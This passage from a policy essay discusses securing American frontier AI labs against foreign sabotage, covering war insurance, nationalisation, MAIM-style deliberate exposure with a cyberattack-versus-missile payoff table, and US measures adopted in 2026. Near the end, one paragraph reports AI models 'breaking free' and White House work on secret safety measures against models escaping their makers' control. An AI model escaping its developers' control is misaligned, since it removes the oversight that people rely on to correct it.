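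Fear of investigation also keeps companies from disclosing hacks. The Foreign Affairs essay points to Singapore and Australia, which separate the teams that help hacked companies from the authorities that might punish them. If a lab calls for help early, investigators have a better chance of identifying the attacker, which makes the threat of retaliation more believable.

### Insurance against acts of war

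Ordinary commercial policies don't cover armed conflict, so owners in risky places buy separate war insurance. In April 2026 an executive at the insurance broker Aon said in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) that the annual price of a $100 million policy in the Gulf had risen from $250,000 to $5 million. Before the war, a developer could insure a single data centre for up to $3 billion, but Aon could now probably arrange no more than $100 million. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $38 billion.

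It isn't always clear what existing insurance policies cover. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the usual exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" is among the most disputed clauses in commercial insurance. Owners have better grounds for a claim when the damaged building is in a Gulf state that isn't a party to the war, but a company planning a data centre can't rely on winning a lawsuit over coverage.

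Harding's third suggestion is that the government look for gaps in this cover and consider acting as a backup insurer. It has already done something similar for shipping. On 3 March President Trump ordered the government's development finance agency to insure trade through the Gulf, though people in the industry questioned whether the plan was feasible (Dyson, Jacobs and Ross, 2026). The result was a $20 billion government-backed facility led by the insurer Chubb, according to Sellers's *The Iran War's hidden insurance crisis*. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) cites this as a sign that governments are increasingly willing to step in.

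Twenty billion dollars would cover only about half the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The insurer would also remain exposed for years, because a data centre can't leave a war zone as a ship can.

After a drone strike, frightened investors could set a country's AI back more than the lost chips would. Insurance can't prevent the strike, but lenders who know that the government will cover war damage are more likely to keep funding new sites. The country then expects less harm from counter-retaliation, which makes it slightly more willing to retaliate.

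But cheap public insurance could encourage companies to build in dangerous places and skimp on protection. The government could charge more for exposed sites and refuse to insure badly protected ones. This might improve security faster than regulation, because a developer that couldn't get insurance would struggle to borrow.

### Government control

The case for taking over the labs is that the government would then bear the whole loss from an attack and could order whatever protection it thought necessary. It could impose SL5 without worrying that one company would fall behind another. A rival would also have less reason to hope that Washington would ignore an attack on what would then be government property.

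Against this, Hendrycks argues that a government crash programme to build superintelligence would invite sabotage. Rivals would take it as a bid for dominance, and they could easily find and attack its data centres. The programme might also lose much of its staff just as rivals grew more frightened of it, because many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries and many others would not get a security clearance.

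Supporters could answer that Chinese leaders may already see the American labs as arms of the state, so a formal takeover would change little. That is plausible if only ownership changed. A takeover that also merged the labs and sped up their work would alarm them much more, and it would still be unclear whether one merged project would be more secure than several.

The government can get many of the benefits of ownership without buying the labs. Nevo notes that American nuclear regulation is a precedent for special rules on screening staff, and many of the country's nuclear power stations are privately owned. *America's Endangered AI* also prefers regulation, and warns against centralisation's "false promise of efficiency and effectiveness". It proposes one binding minimum standard for how frontier labs store model weights, protect training and control access by insiders. A rule that applied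 to every American lab would remove a company's fear of falling behind its domestic competitors, but not its fear of falling behind Chinese ones.

Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres is another compromise. Private labs would keep their staff and research plans, and move their most sensitive models to a protected government site only when they needed to.

### Leaving both sides exposed

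Some supporters of MAIM would deliberately stop short of SL5. Hendrycks thinks protecting labs against superpowers is extremely difficult and much less important than protecting them against terrorists and insiders, for which SL3 or SL4 would be enough. States can deter one another, but nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group that has stolen a dangerous model.

Delaney explains the rest of the reasoning without endorsing it. If labs don't pursue SL5, rival governments can see more of what they are doing and cyberattacks on them are more likely to work, so a frightened rival is less likely to resort to missiles. Delaney lists this as an option for people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence. Those who prefer the race would harden the labs instead.

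The two aims conflict because much of the same security, such as an isolated network, stops both thieves and saboteurs. Suppose that a cyberattack costs the attacker 2 units, in retaliation and other consequences, and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a project, which SL5 would cut to 5 per cent. A missile strike costs 15 and works 90 per cent of the time. The rival's best choice depends on how much it wants to stop the project:

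| Value of stopping the project | Lab below SL5 | Lab at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cyberattack | No attack |
| 30 | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
| 50 | Missile strike | Missile strike |

SL5 prevents an attack in the first row, makes matters much worse in the second and makes no difference in the third. A government that wants to punish an earlier act of sabotage probably belongs in the first row, since it only has to do some damage to make its point. One that fears permanent domination belongs further down. The argument for leaving labs exposed is therefore much stronger when the threat is preventive sabotage than when it is retaliation.

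This also depends on how much the rival expects to lose by launching a missile strike. If it expected a strike on American soil to start a war, and put the loss at 50 instead of 15, missiles would be a losing choice in all three rows. People who believe that nuclear deterrence would hold can favour SL5 without much fear of causing missile strikes.

The strongest objection to deliberate exposure is that a lab can't choose who takes advantage of it. A weakness left in place so that China could stop a runaway project could also be used by Chinese thieves, Russia, North Korea and, as hacking gets cheaper, criminals. The exposure also might not be mutual. American companies' defences are fairly well known, whereas Beijing could promise to leave its labs vulnerable and then secretly build a sealed site.

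Defenders of the idea would reply that a lab can guard against theft without becoming impossible to sabotage. Limits on outgoing data hinder theft but not sabotage, and power and cooling stay exposed at almost any site. Hendrycks has also suggested that states use the threat of sabotage to demand openness from one another, including physical inspections, cameras in data centres, and AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies with an agreement. If these worked, governments would need fewer spies and fewer deliberate weaknesses. Delaney lists research on such verification among the measures that make sense whether or not one supports MAIM. Until that research succeeds, leaving Western labs exposed means trusting Beijing's assurance that China's labs are exposed too.

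### What governments and labs had adopted by late 2026

Washington has mostly chosen voluntary cooperation. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to strengthen the government's networks within 30 days. It also created a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find software flaws and distribute repairs. The section on frontier models rules out its own use as a basis for mandatory licensing. The order sets no security level for labs and contains no promise to retaliate if someone attacks one.

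Technical standards are being developed. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centres with older supercomputers, looks for gaps in their security and makes basic recommendations. The public could comment until 25 September. The draft follows the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the law firm briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In June a House committee approved a bill to give that centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced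 by House Science* (2026).

Some binding rules already apply to data centres. WilmerHale lists government review of foreign investment (including purchases of land near certain military bases), a Justice Department programme that restricts foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips. These deal mainly with who can own a site, see its data or obtain its chips, and don't require an operator to keep a spare transformer.

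The main unresolved question is whether AI should become the seventeenth "critical infrastructure" sector in the United States, alongside dams and hospitals. In June the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) complained that the data centre industry had no such status and that no federal agency was responsible for analysing new risks to it. In August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the designation, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. Companies would get security software, real-time intelligence and help after attacks, often free, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). A former homeland security official told Johnson to expect agencies to fight over which of them would lead.

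Industry groups were still lobbying for the designation in late November. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reports that sources said the designation's main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI companies. The worry is reasonable, because a programme for sharing information about saboteurs could easily collect it about protesters too. Congress could limit what companies and the police may share about people who aren't suspected of a crime, with little loss of security against foreign states.

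The US government may be doing more in private. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Those measures may have more to do with AI models escaping their makers' control than with foreign sabotage. A promise to retaliate can deter a foreign government only if that government knows about it, though defences can work in secret.

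Some allies have useful arrangements that weren't designed for frontier AI. Besides the response teams in Singapore and Australia, *America's Endangered AI* describes a British scheme, Industry 100, in which people from private companies advise the government on cybersecurity.

The labs have gone furthest in preparing for tighter security. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Anthropic reportedly requires several employees, each with a separate key or credential, to approve access to its most sensitive model weights. This requirement, which the company didn't need a government's permission to adopt, would make it harder for a single bribed or threatened employee to steal or tamper with a model.
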